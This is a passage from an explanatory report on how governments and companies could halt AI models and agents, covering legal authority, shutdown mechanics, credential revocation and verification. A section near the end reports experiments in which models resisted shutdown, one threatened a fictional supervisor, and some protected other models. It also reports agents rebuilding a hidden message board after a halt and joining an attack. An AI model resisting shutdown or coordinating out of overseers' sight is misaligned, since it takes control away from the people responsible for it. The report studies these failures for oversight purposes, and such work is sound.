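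Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Federal limits on state AI laws

The federal government may try to block such a law. In 2025 President Trump's spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation, as GovTech reported, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force would have to convince a judge that California's law was unconstitutional or conflicted with federal law, because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

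Congress could override state laws directly. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework nationally, or at least to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A federal floor would let states add stricter rules, which a ceiling would forbid. The three most ambitious bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

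If federal law set a floor, either the federal government or a state could halt a model, and a model halted by both could restart only when both agreed. Suppose California had also ordered Fable 5 offline in June 2026. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, Anthropic would still have needed the state's permission to restart the model, and the state might have required different tests. This would make it harder for one government to allow a dangerous model back too early, but a mistaken halt could last much longer. A ceiling would avoid the duplication. But if Congress imposed a ceiling without creating a federal halt power, officials would have only improvised tools such as the export control letter.

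The scope of a Californian order could also cause a constitutional dispute. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian law on the treatment of pigs raised for pork sold in the state, even though most of the farmers affected were elsewhere. An order to stop serving a model to Californians would be fairly similar, but a worldwide order would also cut off customers in Texas and London, and companies could argue that one state has no right to do that.

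California's best answer is that it would be regulating companies based in the state. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, which gives California a reach that Britain lacks. It would need that reach to stop an escaped agent, because blocking service to Californian customers would not stop one.

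## Switching off a hosted model

To carry out a halt order it accepts as genuine, a provider usually has to stop many copies of a model running on servers in several regions. Other companies may run more copies for their own customers. The provider's ordinary outages and repairs show where a shutdown is likely to go wrong.

### From the order to the last answer

The provider first has to find every deployment of the model, including test systems and backup sites. Its records may be misleading. In July 2025, ChatGPT's search feature began to fail after OpenAI made a faulty change to a system that mainly managed low-priority work. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) explains that the system was also managing live services. A model can also remain in a product after customers think it has gone. GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) announced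 the retirement of GPT-5.2 from most of the coding assistant Copilot, although the model remained in the code review feature.

Next, the provider refuses new requests at its gateway, the system that receives requests and directs them to servers. This is the fastest step, but one wrong rule can block far more requests than intended. In June 2025, a mistaken routing rule made most requests to OpenAI's main chat interface fail for 13 minutes, according to the company's *Increased errors in the API* (2025).

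The provider can let requests that are already running finish, which usually takes seconds or minutes, or drop them immediately. Dropping them is safer if the answers are dangerous. An agent sends a new request for each step of its work, so either way it loses the model by its next step and may leave a job half done.

The provider then stops the inference servers. Blocking the gateway is not enough, because requests sometimes reach the wrong servers. In the worst hour of August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic misdirected 16% of requests for one model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of hardware, and changes can reach them at different times. It began deploying a fix for the routing error on 4 September but did not finish on Amazon's cloud until 18 September. That was a routine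 repair, and the June 2026 shutdown took hours rather than two weeks, but a rushed team could still miss a platform.

The software that manages the servers can fail too. *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, by Willison, describes an outage in December 2024 in which this software went down in most of OpenAI's large server clusters. During such an outage, a provider that relied on the software to stop a model would need another way to do so, such as cutting the servers' power or network connections.

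Stopped servers may also restart by themselves. Cloud software restarts failed programs and moves work away from broken sites, and it may respond to a deliberate halt as it would to a fault. OpenAI (2026) describes a case in which automation undid a decision by engineers. On 25 July a bad configuration disrupted ChatGPT. Engineers removed it within an hour and tried to block its return, but the block failed because of a bug. About an hour and a half later, an automated deployment restored the configuration and caused a second outage. A halted model could come back online the same way, so the provider has to check that its block works and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

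The provider also has to preserve the weights and logs, which investigators may need. Engineers often repair a server by "re-imaging" it (replacing its software with a clean copy), which can erase logs stored only on that machine. The provider should copy the logs elsewhere before re-imaging and suspend any automatic deletion.

Finally, the provider tells users which model has stopped and what they can use instead. These notices can be inaccurate. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) named the wrong model for 38 minutes. In June Anthropic announced on its status page at 8:50 p.m. Eastern Time that it had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). But Willison's script was still getting answers from Fable 5 an hour later. Customers of resellers may hear later than the provider's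 own users. Netlify, a web hosting company that passes requests on to AI models, posted its notice about six and a half hours after Willison's script got its last answer, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

### Copies outside the provider's control

These steps work best on the provider's own service. The table lists the places a model may run, starting with those the provider controls most.

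| Where the model runs | What the provider can do | What an order can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own service | Stop every copy | A complete halt, probably within hours |
| Cloud resellers | Ask each reseller to stop | A complete halt if every reseller cooperates or the order also binds them |
| Customers' own hardware | Refuse to renew licences, or rely on the contract | A halt where the software needs the provider's permission to run; otherwise it depends on each customer |
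| Published weights | Stop offering the download | Fewer new copies |
| Fine-tuned or distilled copies | Stop those it hosts | Little, unless the order covers them and their owners are known |

The June order bound only Anthropic, but the resellers switched the models off at Anthropic's request. If an authority expected a reseller to refuse, it would have to address an order to that reseller directly.

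A model running on a customer's own hardware is harder to stop. If the software has to renew its licence every 24 hours, the provider can stop it within a day by refusing the renewal. Some banks and government agencies want a version that works offline, partly so that nobody outside can interfere with it. To halt those copies, the authority needs the provider's customer list and has to order each customer to stop using the model.

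A developer cannot recall published weights, because they are ordinary files that work without contacting the developer. The developer can end the licence, but this does not disable the files. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of the model WizardLM-2, then withdrew them because the model had not undergone a required safety test. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and some reposted them.

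An authority can still make published weights harder to find and use. It could order hosting sites such as Hugging Face to remove them. A site can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but compressing or slightly changing the weights changes the fingerprint. The authority could also order large cloud companies to stop offering the model. This would matter most for very large models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and fits on a cheap drive, but running it quickly takes several expensive processors, which many users have to rent. A cloud company can easily remove a model from its own catalogue, but it would find it much harder to tell which model a customer has loaded onto a rented machine.

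These measures would stop most casual users and slow some others, but they would not stop a criminal group or foreign government that already had a copy of the model and the hardware to run it.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often for a special purpose. A fine-tuned version may have a new name, and may keep the dangerous ability that led to the order. The provider can stop a fine-tuned version it hosts if its records show which model that version came from. A distilled model is harder to stop because it is trained on the original's answers and contains none of its weights, so an order that names only the original would probably not cover it.

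Halting a hosted model may also achieve little if other models can do the same thing. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot, publishes the weights of many of its models.

### Narrower controls

A provider can often take a less drastic step than stopping the whole model. How well this works depends on what the provider knows about each request.

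| Control | What the provider has to know | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the model down | How many requests each account sends | Easy to measure, but a single answer can still do harm |
| Remove a tool, such as web browsing | Which systems supply the tool | Reliable for the provider's own tools, but customers can connect others |
| Block one kind of request | What the user is trying to do | Misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones |
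| Suspend an account | Which account is responsible | Fast, but the user may open another account or use a reseller |
| Block a country | Where the user is | Works for most people, but not those using a VPN |
| Return to an earlier version | Which version introduced the fault | Good if the fault is new and the old version still works |

Removing a tool is much more dependable than blocking a kind of request. If the provider disconnects web browsing, the model can't use it, whatever the user types. A classifier that blocks hacking requests has to infer the user's intent, but a defender and an attacker may ask the same question. Anthropic could measure how often its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked one known technique, but nobody can measure this for undiscovered techniques.

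Account controls can also block the wrong people. In July 2026, a mistaken requirement for paid credits locked users out of Fable 5 for about 1.2 hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026).

Providers should tell users when they partly restrict a model. Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop advanced language models, without telling users. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company apologised after an outcry and made the limit visible. A secret restriction may be harder to evade, but users could rely on answers the provider has deliberately made worse.

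### What outages reveal about sudden absence

Recent outages are the best available guide to what happens when an AI service disappears without warning.

| Date | Service | Duration | Cause | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 June 2025 | OpenAI | 15 h 24 min | A routine update disconnected servers | Up to 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of requests through the programming interface |
| 19–20 October 2025 | AWS, Northern Virginia | 14 h 32 min | Automated software removed a database's internet addresses | The database, then connections to some customers' applications |
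| 16 July 2026 | Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot | 4 h 31 min | A fault at the company supplying the model | 1.4% of requests on average, 31% at worst |
| 23 July 2026 | OpenAI | 6 h 42 min | A network maintenance error at a supplier | ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, the programming interface and file features |
| 3 September 2026 | Grok | 3 h 37 min | A fault at a data centre in Memphis | Grok's website, apps and programming interface |

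Recovery was often slow and uneven. In June 2025 OpenAI had no emergency tool for reconnecting its servers, so engineers had to re-image them. The service had nearly recovered by 8 a.m. Pacific Time but took another seven hours to recover fully. The AWS outage came in three stages, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025). In the July 2026 outage, OpenAI began moving traffic to other regions after about an hour (OpenAI, 2026). After its supplier repaired the network, the supplier's automatic defences against traffic floods caused a second wave of errors. A halted service could have similar trouble when it restarts, so a provider should bring customers back in stages.

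These incidents are an imperfect guide to the effects of a halt. Even at the worst point in June 2025, about two-thirds of ChatGPT requests still worked, whereas a full halt stops every request to the model and may last for weeks. But a halt of one model can leave the supplier's other models running, which makes the halted model easier to replace. The companies also reported errors and hours but did not estimate lost work or money. The study of Italian programmers during the 2023 ChatGPT block gives a better idea of lost work because it measured their output.

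Amazon's customers may have had only about half an hour to prepare for losing a model in June, much less than customers normally get. GitHub (2026) gave 35 days' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 from Copilot in February. Its notice of 31 March gave 36 days for Claude Sonnet 4, and its notice of 31 July gave 32 days for six models. Each notice suggested replacements. Customers can use those weeks to test whether a new model follows the same instructions and makes different mistakes.

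### What a working fallback requires

A business that can't get advance notice has to prepare a replacement before it needs one. In *Frontier model offline by official order*, written after the June halt, Chizhik (2026) told cloud engineers that the design of their own software determines whether losing a model causes an outage or only a switch to another model.

During the July 2026 fault with Fable 5, Copilot users could avoid the errors by choosing another model or a setting called Auto, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). But GitHub warns in its retirement notices that a company's administrator may first have to enable the replacement model. If the administrator has not done so and is unavailable when the original model stops, users cannot switch to the replacement.

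The business also needs a contract with the second supplier, permission to send it the same data, and tests showing that the replacement can do the job. The second supplier needs enough capacity because thousands of other customers may switch at the same time. A routing change on 14 July 2026 sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small share of its servers, and OpenAI (2026) reports that some users could not load the site or sign in for 40 minutes. A large halt could overload a competitor in the same way.

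Several suppliers can also fail at once. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, and all three had recovered by 1:07 p.m. Eastern Time, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* lists three Anthropic models with errors at the same time, so switching to another Anthropic model might not have helped.

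It is unclear whether the failures were connected. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no evidence of a shared cause, and OpenAI blamed its own routing error. But SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the fault in Memphis, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. Competing AI companies may therefore depend on the same data centre without their customers knowing.

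A second supplier is much less useful when the same cause can take down both. Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a cause they share, both will be down together for at least 8.8 hours a year.

A government could also halt several suppliers at once. An order about a weakness common to most advanced models might cover all the American ones, so a business that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would lose access to both. A smaller model on the business's own hardware would be less exposed, but it might do the job less well, and the business would have to maintain it.

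For some work, the best fallback is a person. The wholesaler's staff could pay urgent invoices through the bank's website if they have their own logins and an up-to-date list of the invoices due. If only the agent has that list, the staff will have to rebuild it before they can safely pay anyone.

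## Stopping agents in the middle of their work

Stopping a model prevents its agents from choosing new steps, but it does not cancel the steps they have already started. Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent now also books freight and edits the stock database. When the provider halts the model, the agent has reserved a shipping container but not confirmed it. It has sent the bank 40 payment instructions, of which the bank has carried out 25. It has also started a program that is still correcting prices in 10,000 stock records.

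### What survives the halt

| What survives | In this example | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled job | A script will pay any overdue invoices at midnight | Delete the schedule |
| Queued messages | The bank still holds 15 payments | Ask the bank to cancel them |
| A program the agent started | The price correction is still running | Stop the program itself |
| A task passed to another agent | The freight company's agent is preparing customs papers | Ask the freight company to stop it |
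| A live credential | The key to the bank account works until it expires | Have the bank revoke it |
| A half-finished transaction | The freight company is holding a container | Confirm or cancel the booking |

An AI agent's work can continue after its operator has shut it down. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a wholesaler that cancels a task, receives an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's token and sees its program exit. The wholesaler could easily believe that everything had stopped, but a queue has already accepted one of the agent's messages, and a worker on another company's system can still turn a reservation into a firm commitment.

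Stopping an agent can even start new work. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that begins a task when the agent's regular signal stops. The operator has to disable that program before stopping the agent.

### What the stop functions in agent software do

Many developers build agents with frameworks, ready-made software that runs the agent's steps and calls its tools. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks with small programs that contained no AI model, so any failure came from the framework. In all six, at least one kind of tool could complete its action after the run appeared cancelled to the program that had started it.

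Five of the frameworks let a developer require human approval before an action. In all five, another action in the same step could go ahead while the first awaited approval. A manager might reject a deposit for a container and find that the agent had already booked the container. This happens only if the model proposes both actions at once, which five models did in 0% to 14% of Khan's main trials. In more realistic customer service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw may rarely matter in everyday use.

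The official documentation often describes these limits openly. The table is based on a comparison in *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) and includes two widely used protocols: A2A, which agents use to pass tasks to one another, and MCP, which connects models to tools.

| Software | Documented way to stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Cancel one task | The task, because the attempt may fail |
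| MCP | Cancel a request or task | The work, because the receiver may ignore the cancellation |
| LangGraph | Cancel one run or several | A tool call that has already started |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Cancel a run immediately or after the current turn | Tools that the software cannot interrupt |
| CrewAI | None, only limits on time and number of steps | The run, until it reaches a limit |

A protocol can't guarantee much more than an attempt to stop, because some work will already be irreversible. The bank can't cancel the 25 payments it has made. But a company under a halt order needs to know which tasks stopped and which did not, and it can't learn that from an acknowledgement alone.

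### At once, at a safe point, or after a wind-down

There are three main ways to stop an agent, and the safest depends on what the agent is doing and why the authority wants it stopped.

| Way to stop | What happens | When it is safer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Controls block every further action, even in the middle of a step | The next action could do serious harm, as when an agent is attacking a system or paying a fraudster | Records that disagree and transactions left half done |
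| At the next safe point | The agent finishes its current step and takes no other | Steps are short and the step itself is harmless | A long step, or a safe point that never comes |
| After a controlled wind-down | The agent takes no new jobs, and the operator finishes, cancels or hands over the old ones | The danger is not immediate and people depend on the work | A faulty agent keeps its access for longer |

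A safe point is a moment when no action is half done and the records agree with one another. For the wholesaler, this could be just after the agent enters a completed payment in the accounts. The price correction has no natural safe point until it finishes, but its designer could create some by making it save its place after every 100 records.

Older industries have faced the same choice. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can usually stop safely with a button, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Plant operators therefore shut equipment down in a set order.

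When a provider halts a hosted model, ordinary software, another model or the customer's staff must handle any wind-down of the agent's work. This is also better when the agent is under suspicion, because an agent that has ignored instructions should not manage its own shutdown.

Operators can also treat each tool differently. The wholesaler could block payments immediately, let the price correction finish its current batch, and give staff until the evening to decide about the container. Zhan and colleagues tested a similar approach in a smart home. One agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule, so the assistant sent wrong commands to a lamp. Meanwhile, an unrelated agent controlled two other devices. The researchers raised an alert 15 seconds after the assistant began work.

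Blocking the schedule at its source came too late, and the assistant sent 13 more wrong commands. Blocking every device stopped the wrong commands but also stopped the unrelated agent. Removing only the assistant's permission to use the lamp stopped all the wrong commands and left the unrelated agent working. But the assistant kept using the faulty schedule to answer users' questions.

This precision depends on up-to-date records of which agent has used what. In a test workflow with 63 agents, the records often reached the central controller more than half a minute late. Only one of 22 runs avoided a faulty action after the alert.

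### A register of agents and their owners

The wholesaler needs a register of its agents because it can't stop a job it doesn't know about. The register should list each agent's identifier, responsible person, credentials, schedules, running programs and delegated tasks. Lu recommends preventing agents from changing these records or the shutdown controls. If the records are incomplete, the operator may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping the right task.

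A halt order is harder to carry out when two departments share an agent. Suppose the freight and returns departments both use an agent that prepares customs papers, and the order covers only freight. Shutting down every agent the freight agent has delegated to would also stop the customs work for returns. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing a single delegation, so that an agent can keep working if it has permission from someone else. The customs agent's operator would still have to cancel the freight jobs already in its queue.

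People outside the company need identifiers as well. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026). The paper calls for a protocol that would let a victim send such a request without making every agent constantly reveal its operator. Most of the 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) don't even disclose by default that they are AI.

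Standards are still immature. *AI Identity* (2026) found none that covers delegation from beginning to end. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites four internet drafts on agents' identity or delegated permissions. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and companies can already use services such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID to manage agents' identities and access, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

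Public listings of agents can also be out of date. In A2A, an "agent card" describes an agent and gives its address. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025), other software may not detect that the owner has withdrawn an agent until it next downloads the card, whereas a rival format, AgentFacts, aims to show a revocation in under a second.

### Credentials that expire and can be revoked

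A credential that lasts five minutes limits how long an agent can act, even if nobody revokes it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests this lifetime as one option, and explains that revocation is difficult mainly because a bank that checks a token without contacting anyone can't tell that the issuer has cancelled it. If the bank asks a central service each time, the issuer can revoke the token at any moment, but every transaction takes slightly longer, which is usually worthwhile for payments.

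OAuth, a common standard for giving software access to accounts, lets a company cancel a particular token. But Zhu and Wang point out that the agent may already have used that token to obtain another one, or to start a job that never checks it again. The company therefore has to trace the credentials obtained with the original token.

A permanent halt also requires removing the agent's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that ending an agent's session can leave its registration and trusted relationships in place. Someone could then reactivate the agent without a new approval.

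### Resuming and reversing the work

A checkpoint is a saved record of a job's progress. It lets the operator resume the job after a halt, but it can be dangerous if it doesn't show which actions have already affected the outside world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which agents restored from a checkpoint made the same payment twice. In Khan's tests, LangGraph repeated an action when it resumed after an approval, while three other frameworks, which kept a record of completed work, did not repeat it.

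The usual protection is to make actions safe to repeat. The wholesaler can give every payment a unique number, and the bank can refuse to process the same number twice. If the agent's software sends all 40 payments again after a restart, the bank makes only the missing 15. This works only if the bank supports these checks and the agent reuses the original numbers.

Some completed steps need to be reversed by a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs each tool call and works backwards through the log after a failure. If the freight agent had reserved a container, paid a deposit and changed the stock records, the software would restore the records, request a refund and then cancel the reservation. The freight company might refuse the refund or charge a fee.

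*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats a rollback as a return to a checkpoint combined with compensating actions. These actions need access to the same bank and booking systems that the halt is supposed to cut the agent off from. Knight Capital likewise needed a working trading system to sell its unwanted shares. The wholesaler therefore needs a separate credential for the clean-up, which should allow only refunds and cancellations and be held by staff instead of the agent.

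### A stop signal the agent cannot override

The most dependable place to block an action is outside the agent, just before the action takes effect. Khan built a gate there, a small separate program that has to approve every action. After a cancellation, the gate blocks any further actions from that run, even if the framework keeps going. It blocked every failure Khan had measured and added about a thousandth of a second to each change. But it can only block actions that pass through it, so if a developer leaves the agent a direct connection to the bank, the agent can bypass the gate.

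### How long a halt takes

A rough estimate of the time to halt is:

Time to halt = authentication + propagation + the longest of (remaining step, credential life, queued work)

Authentication is the time to check that the order is genuine, and propagation is the time the stop signal takes to reach every system. The other three run at the same time, so only the longest counts. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real product. "Active revocation" means the operator cancels credentials centrally and clears the queues.

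| Illustrative times in minutes | Without active revocation | With active revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | 10 | 10 |
| Propagation | 5 | 5 |
| Remaining step | 2 | 2 |
| Credential life | 60 | 1 |
| Queued work | 240 | 3 |
| **Time to halt** | **255** | **18** |

Without active revocation, the halt takes four and a quarter hours, almost all of it waiting for the queue to empty. Shortening the credential's life from 60 minutes to five would make no difference, because the bank has already accepted the queued payments. Active revocation reduces the total to 18 minutes, and authentication takes more than half of that. If a digital signature cut authentication to one minute, the halt would take nine minutes.

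One long step can undo much of the time that active revocation saves. If the price correction takes 40 minutes and nobody can safely interrupt it, the halt still takes 55 minutes.

The formula also holds only if nothing new can start after the signal arrives. If the agent can renew its credential, the credential's life has no fixed end. If nobody deletes the midnight job, it will run ten hours after the order.

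Commands can spread very quickly within one company. In Zhan and colleagues' main tests, 99% of commands reached even the busiest of three sites within about 2.3 seconds. Most of the five minutes in the example is for reaching the bank, the freight company and other outsiders.

### Do models accept being stopped?

An operator who relies on telling an agent to stop depends on how the model responds. The best-known experiments on this come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Palisade's researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

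OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

Unclear instructions may explain much of this, because the models were also told to finish the problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When told to allow a shutdown, the model complied immediately in 84% of runs. Once the researchers made clear that shutdown came first and explained how to comply, it did so in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time they told it that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs under the same clearer instructions.

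A small replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, found the same pattern. o4-mini interfered with the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none with DeepMind's. A result of zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Zero in 1,000 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, which would be 300 agents if 100,000 were running.

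A reader replied to DeepMind that the models had still worked out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, and that clear instructions had merely outweighed this reasoning. This is a serious objection when predicting how more capable models will behave. The motive matters less for a halt order, because an agent that keeps paying suppliers so it can finish the batch does the same damage as one that is trying to survive. Thorstad adds that Palisade used a single harmless task and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

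The newest study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), is much broader. It inserted stop requests into recorded software tasks and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models had a way to check the request's digital signature. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any set, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with published weights, reached 11.7% on one.

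Some models kept working even after confirming that the request was genuine, often because they put the task first or had nearly finished. In the recordings of real developers' work, nearly a fifth of the failures were not defiance, because the models agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

Without a signature check, the models did far worse. On one set of tasks, Fable 5's failure rate rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's from 11.7% to 47.5%. Ignoring an unsigned message can be sensible, because an attacker might have written it. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake stop requests that researchers hid in files, while Fable 5 obeyed one. An operator that relies on messages alone therefore risks having agents ignore real orders or obey forged ones.

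These tests recorded a model's replies without shutting anything down. They covered only software work and did not examine whether a model would try to prevent an operator from sending the request. According to Thorstad, Anthropic reported such a test in 2025, in which Claude 4 threatened a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. Models may also act to protect other models, and did so more often when they knew others were present, according to a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026). An operator should therefore not rely on one agent to shut down the rest.

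OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face attack show how a halt can fail outside a planned shutdown test. Before the attack, agents that were supposed to work separately had used a shared software store as a message board. Zhan and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the store, but that newly started agents built another board within two days. About 1,200 agents used the new board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Perez treats the incident as evidence that agents now resist being stopped outside the laboratory. The failed halt, at least, can be explained more simply by OpenAI stopping one group of agents and then starting others without closing the route the first group had used.

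### Which agents could comply today

Perez had two AI models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In most of the incidents involving agents where a stop was possible but absent, the technical means were missing. Reported incidents are not a fair sample of all AI use, but Khan's tests point to the same weakness.

| Type of agent | Could it comply? | Why |
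|---|---|---|
| Runs on its provider's servers and uses only the provider's tools | Largely | The provider can stop the model, the agent software and the tools together |
| Runs inside a company that sends every action through one gate | Largely, if the register is complete | The company can block actions and revoke credentials centrally |
| Uses an ordinary framework, long-lived keys and its own schedules | Not reliably | Tools, programs and scheduled jobs can outlast the run |
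| Passes tasks to other companies' agents | Only in part | Each company has to stop its own agents |
| Runs published weights for an unknown owner | No | The authority doesn't know whom to order |

These judgements are based on how the parts behave, because Khan tested frameworks, not finished products. Developers also publish little that would settle the matter. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents they studied, and found nothing public in 135 of the 240 cases.

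The wholesaler's agent falls into the third and fourth groups. The wholesaler could fix most of the third group's problems itself by listing the agent's jobs, replacing its long-lived keys and putting a gate in front of the bank and the database. To stop the customs papers, it would still need to reach someone at the freight company.

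## Proving that a service has stopped

No single observation can prove that a model has stopped, though a single answer is enough to prove that it is running. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, for example, the error message in Willison's log showed only that he had lost access. A model that appears to have stopped might still be answering requests under another name or in another region, the developer's staff might still be using it, or a customer might be running a private copy.

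### What "stopped" can mean

A provider that reports that a service has stopped could mean any of three things:

- Public access has ended, so no customer can get an answer from the model.
- All inference has ended, so no copy is producing output for anyone, including the developer's own staff.
- Nothing that the model's agents started is still running.

Customers can help check that public access has ended, but only the companies that run the servers have the records to show that inference has ended. A verifier has to ask the deployers whether the agents' work has ended. In the invoice example, the provider's logs would show that the agent had stopped sending requests, but only the wholesaler and its bank could confirm that the midnight payment script was no longer in place.

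### Six ways to check

The table runs from the weakest method to the strongest.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Access needed | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Who is responsible if the claim is false | Lies and honest mistakes | None | Yes |
| Outside test requests | That the tested accounts can't reach the model | Internal use and private copies | A customer account | Yes, but tests for disguised models are new |
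| Logs and telemetry | Which models ran, where and when | Servers that keep no logs, and altered records | The provider's records | Yes, if the provider kept them |
| Billing and power records | Machines or electricity use that the provider has not explained | Which model is running | Records from cloud companies and data centres | The records exist, but a regulator may have no right to them |
| On-site inspection | What the inspected machines are running | Other sites, and work moved before the visit | Entry to the building and control of the machines | Yes, where the law allows it |
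| Hardware that reports what it runs | A record that is hard to falsify | Processors without the feature | Suitable processors and a way to check their reports | Only in part |

An executive who could face prosecution has a good reason to check before signing a statement that the service has stopped. But even an honest statement can be premature, as Anthropic's notice about Fable 5 was in June.

Outside testers have particular trouble detecting a halted model that is still running under another name. A provider could claim to be using an older model while sending some requests to the halted one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains how a dishonest provider could defeat simple tests by recognising the test questions or by randomly mixing answers from two models.

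*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that needs only the text of the answers. It measures how unusual each answer would be for the model the provider claims to be using, allows for ordinary differences in settings, and counts the answers that still look out of place. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a different model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. This is good enough to tell a regulator where to look, but not to prove a violation, because up to about seven in every 100 honest services could fail. The researchers used models with published weights, and testing a closed model would probably require the developer's help.

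A provider could instead prove which model it used. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular answer. Such proofs could show that customers were getting the older model after a halt, but not that the halted model was idle, because a provider would not produce proofs for answers it wanted to hide.

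Power records can miss a small hidden copy of the model. If a data centre draws 10 megawatts and the copy runs on one server that draws 10 kilowatts, it accounts for a thousandth of the total, and normal changes in demand would easily hide it.

### Accounting for every processor

A verifier can also check what all the processors are doing instead of searching for the halted model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes this for large-scale computing. If, according to the records, permitted work used all of a company's computing time, none was left for forbidden work.

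The records have to be very accurate. A company with 10,000 processors has 240,000 processor-hours a day. If it can account for 99.5% of them, the remaining 1,200 are enough to run six copies of a model around the clock on eight processors each. The verifier also has to know about every processor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats finding the hardware as a separate goal from checking that known hardware is not being used for a large training run. A halt order is harder to verify than a ban on such training because a large training run occupies thousands of processors for weeks, while a finished model may need only a few.

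Some of these tools are much closer to use than others. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades possible measures by technological readiness. Periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres get the highest grade, meaning no technological hurdle remains. Monitoring through special hardware features gets the lowest, which is for ideas without a working prototype. Some AI processors on sale can already sign a record of the software they load, but a regulator would need that feature on every relevant processor.

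Inspection works only if the model is in a data centre that somebody can find. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing an escaped AI system through its internet address, but warn that finding one that has spread across personal computers could be effectively impossible.

### How many checks are enough?

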